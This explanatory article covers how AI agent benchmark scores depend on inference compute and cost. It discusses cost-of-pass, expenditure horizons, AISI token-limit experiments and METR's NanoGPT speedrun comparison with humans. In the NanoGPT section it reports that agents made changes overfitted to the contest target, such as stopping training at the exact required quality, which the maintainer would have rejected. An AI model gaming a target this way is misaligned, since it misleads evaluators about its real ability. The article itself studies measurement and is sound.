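# Reporting AI agent performance as a function of inference compute and cost

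## Why an agent's score needs a budget attached

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a computer executes it, and the output goes back into the model's input. This repeats until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit. The software around the model, called the scaffold, provides the tools and memory and contains the rules for when to stop. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grading procedure, and usually publish a single number for each agent, such as the percentage of tasks it solved.

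Each pass through the loop costs money because providers charge for model use by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word or part of one. Tokens are also the usual measure of inference compute (or test-time compute), the computation that a trained model uses while it works on a task. Agents use a lot of it. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, reports that one agent took in an average of 127.5 million tokens and wrote 15.0 million per run through all 75 competitions. Input is much larger than output because the model typically rereads the record of its earlier steps at every new step.

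Spending more usually raises an agent's score. The agent can work longer on one attempt, or it can make k attempts and keep the best, which researchers call best-of-k. On *MLE-bench*, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o won a medal in 17.0% of the competitions with six attempts at each. The same scaffold with a stronger model, o1-preview, won medals in 16.9% with one attempt, and roughly doubled that score with six. Without the number of attempts, 17.0% and 16.9% would make the two models look equally capable. A score reported without a budget doesn't separate what the model can do from how much was spent running it. For this reason, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, want evaluators to report capability as a function of inference compute.

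### The case for cost control, and current practice

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), the standard early statement of the problem, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues at Princeton re-ran three published coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents had elaborate designs for debugging their code, searching through alternative solutions or "reflecting" on their errors. The researchers compared them with three very simple baselines. One called the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests that came with the problem. Another did the same but made the model's output slightly more random each time. A third started with a cheap model and switched to a more expensive one after each failure.

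The baseline with rising randomness was as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents, within statistical error. Two of those agents cost over 50% more than it did, and the third cost over 50 times more. None of the papers that introduced them had reported cost as a main result. Kapoor and colleagues also cited AlphaCode, an earlier code-writing system, whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. They concluded that evaluators must control for cost even if they do not care about money, because retrying raises accuracy but evaluators learn nothing from it about how to design an agent. The logic of this argument holds even though HumanEval is now an easy test and the models are obsolete, and even if debugging and reflection justify their cost on harder problems, as the researchers allowed they might.

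Some evaluators now report the cost next to the score, which helps, but both numbers need to cover the same number of runs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven models on 36 long research and engineering tasks, three times per task. They report the best score from the three runs next to the average cost of one run. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 came first with 0.790 on a scale from 0 to 1, at $89.9 per task, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 0.772 at $16.5. Three runs cost about $270 per task with Opus 4.7 and about $50 with GPT-5.5. The average scores for a single run are 0.739 and 0.663, respectively.

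The best of three GPT-5.5 runs scores higher than one run of Opus 4.7, 0.772 against 0.739, and the three runs together cost less. This comparison assumes the user can tell which of the three is best, which the benchmark's automatic grader makes easy here. Opus 4.7 still has the highest score, at $270. Nobody measured what GPT-5.5 would score for the same $270, which would pay for sixteen runs.

Papers that report agent scores often omit the cost altogether. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that attempt scientific research, argues that readers can't tell whether a gain came from a better method or more spending unless the budget is disclosed and matched. A matched budget sets the same limit, in one common unit, for every party in a comparison. The survey draws partly on *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*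 (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026), an audit of twelve well-known papers, eight of them on agent benchmarks. The audit scored each paper on five items, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Cost had the lowest average across the eight agent papers, at 0.00, and the next lowest item, the breakdown of failures, averaged 0.31.

That zero is slightly too low. One of the eight papers, *MLE-bench*, includes the token counts given above in its limitations section, and the audit's rules treat token counts as full disclosure. Moghadasi and Ghaderi could not load the paper's text and scored it from the abstract and the code repository. With the correction, the average rises to about 0.13, still the lowest of the five. The audit is also a pilot, scored by one person in one pass, and it covers papers that introduced benchmarks, so it does not measure how today's developers report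 their results.

### Score curves and what to read off them

The remedy is to treat the score as a function of the amount spent. An agent that spends x reaches a score of s_A(x), and a human who spends the same amount reaches s_H(x). The inverses, s_A⁻¹(s) and s_H⁻¹(s), give the smallest amount each must spend to reach a score of s. A July 2026 note by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, sorts the common ways of reporting capability by what each uses from these two functions.

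As an invented example, suppose that an agent with a budget of x dollars scores s_A(x) = √(x/1000) and a human with the same budget scores s_H(x) = x/2000. The agent's score rises quickly at first and then more slowly, while the human's rises at a constant rate. METR thinks that most current tasks look roughly like this, with agents ahead on small budgets and humans ahead on large ones.

| Spending | Agent's score | Human's score | Human cost of the agent's score | Saving from using the agent |
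|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0.5 | 0.125 | $1,000 | $750 |
| $1,000 | 1 | 0.5 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $4,000 | 2 | 2 | $4,000 | $0 |
| $9,000 | 3 | 4.5 | $6,000 | −$3,000 |

Most benchmarks report the score at a single budget. This loses no information if the score stays flat beyond a modest sum. Here it does not, and the choice of budget determines the winner. The agent leads 1 to 0.5 at $1,000 but trails 3 to 4.5 at $9,000.

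**Score at the plateau.** Evaluators may instead raise the budget until more spending adds almost nothing, and report the score there. The invented agent has no such point, because quadrupling its budget always doubles its score. For curves like this, METR suggests reporting the rate of return, for example the percentage by which the score grows when spending grows by 1% (here about 0.5%). McFadyen and colleagues point out that a time-out or a cap on the number of steps can also produce an apparent plateau.

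**Spending at fixed score** is the cost of reaching a chosen score, such as $4,000 for a score of 2 with this agent. Economists of AI use this measure to track falling prices, but it is undefined for an agent that cannot reach the score at any price. This limitation matters because a new model's main contribution may be to reach scores that earlier models could not.

**Time horizon** is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%. For each task, the evaluators choose a reference score and establish how long a human needs to reach it. They then run the agent at one budget and record only whether it reached that score. Suppose the reference score in the example is 1.5, which costs a human $3,000 to reach. The agent fails with a budget of $1,000 and passes with $2,250, so the horizon depends on the budget, which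 the horizon figure doesn't show. A continuous version uses the agent's actual score and finds what a human would have needed to match it. In the example, a human would have needed $2,000 to match an agent that spent $1,000. This version makes better use of the data, but it requires the whole human curve and doesn't work when the agent scores higher than any human did.

The **expenditure horizon** is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a human who spends the same, or sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)}. In the example it is $4,000, where both score 2. METR researchers introduced the measure in July 2026 and applied it to NanoGPT, a small language model. The measure uses both curves in full, but it can be unstable if their slopes are similar. If an evaluator measured the invented agent's scores 10% too low, the horizon would drop from $4,000 to $3,240. If the agent's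 score had grown with x to the power 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same error would have cut the horizon by about 65%.

**Cost saving** is the largest difference, across all levels of spending x, between what a human would have charged for the agent's score and what the agent cost, max{s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x}. In the example this difference is 2000√(x/1000) − x, which peaks at $1,000 when x is $1,000. At that point one more dollar buys 1/2000 of a point from either the agent or the human, and beyond it the human gives more improvement per dollar. If a human can pick up where the agent stopped, the best way to spend $9,000 is to give the agent the first $1,000 and the human the other $8,000, for a score of 1 + 4 = 5. The human alone would reach 4.5 and the agent alone 3.

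**Human-relative cost** is the human's cost of reaching a given score divided by the agent's, s_H⁻¹(s)/s_A⁻¹(s). It is 4 in the example at a score of 0.5, 2 at a score of 1, and 0.67 at a score of 3, so a quoted value is useless without its target score. It stays the same at every score only if one curve is a horizontally stretched copy of the other. Its inverse, the agent's inference cost on a task divided by the human cost of the same task, is the cost ratio.

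Several of these measures stop working when the agent outperforms the human at every budget. For example, a better invented agent, with s_A(x) = x/1000, scores twice as high as the human at every budget. It has no finite expenditure horizon, and the saving grows without limit. Human-relative cost still works, because it equals 2 at every budget and would be higher for an even better agent. METR expects human comparisons in general to stop being useful as models get very good.

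An evaluator can measure how an agent's score changes with its budget by recording the score throughout one long run or by starting separate runs with different limits. The two methods may give different results, because an agent that knows its budget may approach a task differently, as a person would with a week instead of a day. METR therefore recommends telling both agents and humans their budget and how they will be scored. A larger budget can also lower the score. When *MLE-bench* gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition instead of 24 and graded the solution its scaffold had selected every hour, the number of medals mostly rose slowly but sometimes fell, because the scaffold did not reliably pick the best solution.

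The reported spending should include everything, not just the agent's tokens. In machine-learning research, a large part of the total can be experiment compute, the cost of running experiments, whether an agent or a human runs them. One pass through *MLE-bench* at 24 hours per competition takes 1,800 GPU-hours, and the tokens are an additional cost.

### Cost-of-pass

On many tasks an attempt either succeeds or fails, and a buyer wants to know the price of a success. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines this price as v = C/R, where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. An attempt that costs $2 and works 25% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $8, because one success takes four attempts on average. If the agent never succeeds, the cost-of-pass is infinite.

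Dividing by R assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. That is reasonable for fresh runs on a single problem, but not across a whole benchmark. If an agent solves half of the problems 50% of the time and never solves the other half, its overall success rate is 25%. At $2 per attempt, a success costs $4 on average in the first half, but the agent will never succeed in the second half, however much is spent. Erol and colleagues therefore compute the cost per success for each problem, from repeated attempts with the same prompt and settings, before averaging.

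Stopping at the first success also requires someone to recognise it. A programmer with a good set of tests can do so for almost nothing. If a specialist has to read each answer, at $3 a reading, say, the $8 in the example becomes ($2 + $3)/0.25 = $20. If nobody can check the answers, the formula doesn't apply, because nobody knows when to stop. A 2024 study by Brown and colleagues, which METR cites, found that without automatic checking, the usual methods of choosing among many answers, such as majority vote, stopped improving after a few hundred samples.

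To include people in the comparison, Erol and colleagues take the cheaper of the best model and a qualified expert on each problem. They assume the expert is nearly always right, so the expert's cost-of-pass is just the fee. This understates the cost of experts wherever they make mistakes. By the same formula, an expert who charges $60 and is right 60% of the time costs $100 per correct answer.

### Tokens, dollars or hours

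The unit of x is also a choice, and it can change the ranking. One advantage of tokens is that a count made today will still be correct in five years. McFadyen and colleagues measure budgets in tokens, counting a model's input, output and reasoning tokens but not those of the model that grades it. However, tokens from different models differ in price and in the computation behind them, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) calls token counts incomparable across models and providers. In tests by Li and colleagues, GLM-5.2 used 29.4 million tokens per task and GPT-5.5 used 3.2 million, a ratio of nine to one, while the ratio in dollars was two to one, $33.0 to $16.5. Token counts also can't be used to compare agents with humans.

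Measuring cost in dollars puts people and agents on one scale, and buyers care about it directly. But prices change, and bills are harder to reconstruct than they look. Providers charge separately for new input, output, and input stored from an earlier call (the prompt cache), which is much cheaper to read again. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recomputed the costs of 333 runs on a public leaderboard from the token logs. The typical published cost was right, but the worst was 11.7 times the correct cost, at $489.29 for a run that cost $41.76, apparently because the leaderboard had counted cached tokens twice. Sixteen runs of OpenAI's o3 were listed at five times their current cost because OpenAI had since cut its prices.

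List prices also don't reliably predict what a model will cost to run. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports that in an earlier study of 336 model-task comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in about a third of them, because models differ so much in how many tokens they use.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed publishing input and output token counts along with dollar costs, so that anyone can recalculate the costs at current prices. Reports should also list cached tokens separately. Li and colleagues priced all input as if no cache existed, which is consistent across models but overstates the actual cost wherever a provider offers cache discounts.

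Wall-clock time matters when there is a deadline, and it is the natural unit of human work, but it is a poor measure of an agent's effort. Ten attempts in parallel take about as long as one and cost ten times as much, and speed depends on the provider's hardware. Equal time limits also don't produce equal spending. *Beyond Final Scores* gave all seven models the same time limit on each task, which ranged from 2 to 12 hours, yet GPT-5.5 stopped after 70 minutes on average, and the mean cost per task ran from $3.9 for the cheapest model to $89.9 for the most expensive. Dollars are therefore the best default for comparing agents with people, with tokens and elapsed time also reported.

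Whatever the unit, charts of score against spending nearly always have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step to the right multiplies the cost. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that a straight line on such a chart means every further point costs a multiple of the last, even though it looks like steady progress. Its main example is OpenAI's announcement of o3 on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. o3 scored far above its predecessor o1, but the most expensive version of o3 used over a thousand times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1. That came to about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. Two models can be compared like for like only where their cost ranges overlap, and OpenAI had not published results for o1 and o3 at any common cost.

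Differences between agents' scores also have to be larger than the noise. On each of seven benchmarks, Srinivasan and Menzies took the agents that no cheaper agent equalled or beat, and tested whether each step up in price brought a statistically significant gain in accuracy. In 27 of 35 steps it did not. On a 48-task version of the software benchmark SWE-bench, the leading run cost $170.78. Another run cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 percentage points lower, but even that gap was not significant. With 48 tasks, a difference must be at least 12.5 points to pass their test, even if one agent solves every task on which the two differ.

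## Experiments that change how much an agent may spend

McFadyen and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), directly tested how much a token limit lowers scores. AISI is a government body that evaluates advanced models. They ran six models on five benchmarks, using three successive releases each from Anthropic (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They also reused AISI's earlier results on two sets of cybersecurity exercises, which brings the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. The limit for each attempt at a task ranged from 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.

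A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold used context compaction to let agents use that many tokens. Whenever the record of an agent's work grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. Agents could also submit an answer, reconsider and submit another, up to 999 times. The attempt ended if three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

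On the five main benchmarks, each agent made ten attempts at every task, five without feedback and five with it. Without feedback, the agent received the same neutral acknowledgement after every submission. With feedback, it received a message saying whether the answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the feedback was the number of points earned. On the cyber exercises, each agent made five attempts per task, all with feedback.

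To build the score curve, the researchers took from each attempt i its final credit s_i (1 if any submission was correct, otherwise 0) and the number of tokens κ_i that the agent had used when it first earned that credit. The curve for one attempt is then

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

and the curve for a benchmark is the average over all attempts. Suppose that an agent makes five attempts at a task, succeeds after 0.4, 2 and 8 million tokens, and fails twice. Its curve steps up to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at those three points.

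A curve built this way can never fall, since a correct answer still counts even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. Its scores at low budgets also come from long runs, so they may not match what agents would score under a tight limit.

### Gains beyond the usual limits

The researchers compared scores at their own limit with scores at the limit that published evaluations typically use. The gains in the table are averages across the six models.

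| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
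| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only 12 tasks. Each task counts for 8.3 points, so the average gain is about 1.4 more tasks solved, and the stated uncertainty is ±11.0 points.

The paper's gains on the two software benchmarks are smaller than the gain of about 25% reported in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post on the same research, because the paper measures from a higher starting point. The blog post measures from 1 million tokens to 10 million, while the paper starts at the top of the usual range, which is 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the improvement happens below those levels.

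The fairer starting point depends on how people usually run these tests. TerminalBench limits the time for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, and McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into tokens by measuring how many their own agents had used when each limit was reached. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the 3.3-hour limit, which only the longest tasks get. The median limit is 15 minutes, so the usual budget for most tasks is much closer to 1 million tokens. The 1.3-point gain therefore understates how much the standard limits lower the score. SWE-Bench Pro evaluations allow between 50 and 250 steps, and a 50-step test also falls on the steep part of the curve.

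Raising a token limit also doesn't help an agent that stops before reaching it. Without feedback, agents used up their tokens in only 8% of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and in none on HealthBench. The other attempts ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer. McFadyen and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound because a scaffold that got agents to try something new might have produced larger gains.

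They count a model as having plateaued if its score rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens over the last doubling. The bar for still rising is therefore low, at a gain of about 0.3 points over that doubling. All six models were still rising on TerminalBench, but with 430 attempts per model in each condition, two late successes are enough to clear that bar. The evidence from the 71 shorter cyber exercises is firmer, because all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens and AISI found that about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within 16,000 tokens.

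Readers often can't tell where a published score lies on such a curve. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, company announcements and leaderboards that report results on these benchmarks. Of these sources, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model's curve can be higher because the model solves tasks older ones could not, succeeds more often on the same tasks, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these effects on six benchmarks, leaving out the longest cyber exercise because it is a single task. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two attempts, so one lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a success takes.

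Reach grew on all six benchmarks. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance of being able to solve a task of average difficulty rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 on the cyber exercises, but by only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

Efficiency improved on four of the six, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was largest on the cyber exercises, where the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens per success as the oldest. That comparison mixes tasks of different difficulty, since newer models also solve harder ones. On the 27 cyber tasks that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

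A low token limit exaggerates the progress that comes from greater efficiency, because newer models fit more successes under the same cap, but it understates progress on harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens. Although newer models did better on average, AISI found that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Feedback and parallel attempts

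Telling an agent that its answer is wrong can raise its score substantially. On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions solved rose by 25.2 percentage points from the first submission to the last when agents received this feedback, and by 9.3 points when they didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

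The score with feedback on Humanity's Last Exam doesn't describe ordinary use, because someone who asks a hard question usually has no answer key. Feedback shows whether an answer is right, so the agent doesn't have to work out when to stop, which is normally part of answering. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions so that agents could not try every option, but on the remaining questions agents still gained from a dozen or so submissions, many of them short guesses. Feedback is more realistic in programming, where automatic tests can supply it.

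Scores without feedback are somewhat inflated too, because any correct submission counts, even if the agent abandoned it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where agents often found a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall.

An evaluator can also divide a budget among several shorter attempts. The study compared one attempt that could use the whole budget with ten that could each use a tenth of it, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short attempts solved 60.6% of the questions and the single long one solved 41.7%. Splitting the budget gained 6.3 points on TerminalBench and 2.8 on both FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent needs a long run to make progress. Ten attempts began to outperform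 one at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only above 23 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of the six models did worse with ten attempts than with one.

HealthBench gained the most from splitting, rising from 50.1% to 78.4%, even though longer attempts hardly helped there. Part of this gain may come from grading errors. A language model grades the answers, and when the researchers checked its scores against those of two stronger models, 17% were more than 0.2 too high, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and a similar share were too low by more than 0.2. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out on average. However, a task counted as solved if the best of ten answers scored above 0.38, and the highest of ten noisy scores tends to be one that is too high.

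### How a limit changes a trend

AISI also tracks how fast models are improving at cyber tasks, using the time horizon at 80% reliability. With its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, it estimated in February 2026 that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the current best models rose from about 2 hours to 14.

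Raising the limit to 50 million tokens also made the fitted trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4 months to 2.5. The trend steepened because the extra tokens raised newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models'. A limit affects long tasks most because agents need more tokens for tasks that take humans longer, and those are the tasks on which newer models outperform older ones.

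The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation and is not well supported, although the direction of the change is. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) notes that its longest task takes an expert 12 hours and that only six tasks take eight hours or more, with few timed human attempts at those six. It also reports that without the 2.5-million-token limit, models succeed so often that a horizon becomes "impossible to calculate". The later estimate at 50 million tokens comes from a statistical fit that penalizes extreme values, a common way to get a finite answer when there are few failures.

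AISI keeps the low limit to compare new models with old ones. This is reasonable for a trend line, as long as readers know that it shows progress at 2.5 million tokens. As prices per token fall, reaching the limit also costs less.

A study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research suggests the same. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of about three hours with two million tokens per task, as The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizon rose to 10.5 hours when Lyptus reran the failed tasks with 10 million tokens, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the results. Some of that increase probably comes from giving only the failed tasks a second try.

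### Budgets in safety thresholds

In June 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that evaluators need to rethink how they test models because performance now depends so much on inference compute. He compared GPT-5.5 with its predecessor GPT-5.4 at equal numbers of tokens and argued that performance plateaus at higher token counts as models improve. He also objected that safety thresholds are set without a stated compute budget. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposed that evaluators publish curves of performance against compute. He also wants developers to account for realistic high-compute use in their preparedness frameworks, the documents that set out which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards.

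An illustration in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) shows why a capability threshold should specify a token budget. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If a framework requires safeguards at a 20% success rate but doesn't specify a budget, the same model could fall below or above the threshold depending on how many tokens it is given.

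There is some evidence that newer models can use larger budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in AISI's study levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) suggests that this is because early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 could use only about as much compute per task as they had used in training, while newer models can go beyond that. Tillman thinks that developers began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some domains. Outsiders can't easily check this explanation, because they don't know how much compute a model used per task in training.

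Ruiloba Portilla (2026) is more sceptical of endless gains. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports diminishing returns and eventual plateaus among the models released in every half-year examined. Diminishing returns alone don't contradict Brown. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of tokens added about the same number of points, so returns diminished without a plateau. The plateaus are a better objection, but scores generally peaked at higher token counts over time. The analysis mostly compares different models that used different amounts of compute, so it can't show where any one of them would have stopped improving.

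These experiments are fairly affordable, at least with limits up to tens of millions of tokens. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

Developers' own largest runs far exceed AISI's highest token limit. Xu Chao (许超) reports in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, an article about an interview with Brown, that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens over 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. This is 1,300 times AISI's limit, although it averages only 13 million tokens per agent. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost of about $80 for the longest cyber exercise, which has a limit of 100 million tokens. At that rate, 130 billion tokens would cost about $100,000, and five such attempts at each of 71 tasks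 would cost about $37 million, so no evaluator can test routinely at that scale.

Evaluators would therefore have to extrapolate from runs with smaller budgets, and nobody has shown that this works. AISI lists it as an open question. Extrapolation could fail on AISI's longest cyber exercise, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded a completion rate of zero and given no sign that models could complete it with more. Partial credit helps because it shows progress before the first full success. But curves can also level off without warning, as the older models' did on FrontierMath.

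AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach has stopped rising. That would work for HealthBench, where a small budget is enough, but not yet for the cyber exercises, where the models were still improving at the budget limit. A framework needs another basis for its budget in those exercises, and the natural one is how much a plausible attacker could spend, which is much more for a state than for a lone criminal. The score at that budget is a lower bound, because an attacker may have a better scaffold than the evaluator.

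## Tests that compare agents and human experts on one budget scale

To say whether an agent outperforms a person, researchers need a curve of score against budget for each. METR drew both curves in RE-Bench (2024), a benchmark on which agents and human experts attempted the same AI research tasks. METR's later posts summarize the result, saying that agents scored higher than humans at small budgets but lower at large ones. METR's July 2026 note adds that RE-Bench plotted scores against both time and money, that the money axis left out the cost of experiments, and that RE-Bench did not use the point where the curves crossed to measure the agents' ability. According to *weirdml time horizons*, a forum post on a different benchmark, RE-Bench allowed its experts to use language models, so the human curve does not show purely human performance.

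METR sees the same crossing in PaperBench (2025), which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best agent of early 2025 scored 27% on a subset where the human baseline was 41%. The survey found no later results, so the results on both benchmarks come from models that are now old.

### Why the curves cross

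Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain the crossing with a simple model. Possible improvements to a piece of software are apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them. An agent finds apples faster per dollar but can reach only the lowest share, λ. If r_A and r_H are the rates at which the agent and the human find apples, then after spending x the share of apples still on the tree is

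λe^(−r_A·x) + (1 − λ) for the agent alone, and e^(−r_H·x) for the human alone.

Suppose the agent can reach 40% of the improvements and searches ten times as fast per dollar as the human, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000. With $1,000, the agent finds 25% of all the improvements and the human 10%. With $5,000, they are almost level at just over 39%. With $10,000, the human has found 63%, while the agent has levelled off at 40%.

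The model also explains why running a good agent twice doesn't double the gain. In the example, the agent's second $5,000 adds 0.3 percentage points, while the human's adds 24. For the same reason, an agent will look weaker on software that another agent has already improved, so an expenditure horizon depends on both the agent and the starting point. The model assumes a fixed ceiling, and METR says the model need not be taken literally.

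### The NanoGPT study

METR compared agents and human experts on one budget scale using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under a minute and a half.

Nobody had timed the contributors, so METR had to reconstruct the human curve. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which took them 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. It also used Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each record from the code and related discussion, and got 10 hours per 1%. METR multiplied this by 1.58 to match what the two contributors had said about their six records, and settled on 16 hours per 1%, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

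The two methods agree partly because METR adjusted one to fit the other. The uncertainty in the scaling factor alone (1.07 to 2.62) puts the price of a 1% speedup between roughly $1,600 and $3,900. The true price could easily be higher, because METR left out about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion that one contributor reported. That is about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours that an average record in the interviews took. Counting similar time for every contributor would roughly double the price.

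METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including GPU time, and up to five days to improve on record 78, which stood at 85.56 seconds. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the fastest will seem to make progress even if every variant is equally good. To remove this effect, METR re-ran each promising solution at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Opus 4.8 kept a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%.

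At a human price of $2,500 per 1%, the six expenditure horizons range from $0 to $3,300. The highest, for Opus 4.8, would pay for 22 hours of human work. METR also calculated the two best models' horizons at a lower and a higher price.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR describes the ranking as roughly preserved, but it flips at the lowest price. The length of the horizons also depends heavily on the human price. Raising that price from $1,000 to $2,500 per 1% multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by 27. At $1,000, humans overtake both agents almost immediately, before the agents have made most of their gains. Humans priced at $10,000 overtake them only after the agents have nearly stopped improving, so the horizon is little more than the agent's final speedup multiplied by the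 human price. The $14,400 figure exceeds the runs' $10,000 spending limit, so it depends on an assumption about how Opus 4.8 would have performed with more money.

METR did one long run per model, and its error bands cover only the noise in timing each solution. At the middle price, the two horizons differ by about 0.4 percentage points of speedup, and a second run of each model might have reversed their order.

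The comparison also counts GPU costs for agents but not for humans. The omission matters little for the two contributors, who each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs over all their records, which would add less than 10% to their labour cost. For the agents, experiments made up about 70–90% of the total cost in most runs, because METR gave them continuous access to 32 H100s, while contributors mostly worked on one GPU. METR thinks a cheaper set-up would not change the horizons dramatically, and the figures at the middle price support this. A human could have matched Opus 4.8's 1.5% speedup for $3,750, so even if the agent had worked for free, its horizon could not have exceeded that amount without a larger speedup.

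The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have rejected several as too closely fitted to the exact target, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached the required quality. The acceptable changes accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. At METR's price, a human would charge about $2,250 and $1,250, respectively, for those portions.

Newer models do better on a related contest. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 models on a version about improving the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the model's weights. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. But Fable 5 worked for 8.7 days and GPT-5.5 for only 1.1. The results listed for the 24-hour mark work out to about 41%, 16% and 8%, so Fable 5 is still well ahead at equal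 time, but by half as much. Prime Intellect gives no human costs, so these results can't be converted into expenditure horizons.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests recruited human experts under the same limits as agents. It is meant to measure "experimental taste", the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The person or model being tested therefore describes experiments but writes no code. A separate agent, always Opus 4.8, implements each experiment and reports the result. The eight tasks are unpublished and include choosing training data for a model. Each attempt allows 40 hours of computing on one H100 within 120 hours of elapsed time, with unlimited tokens.

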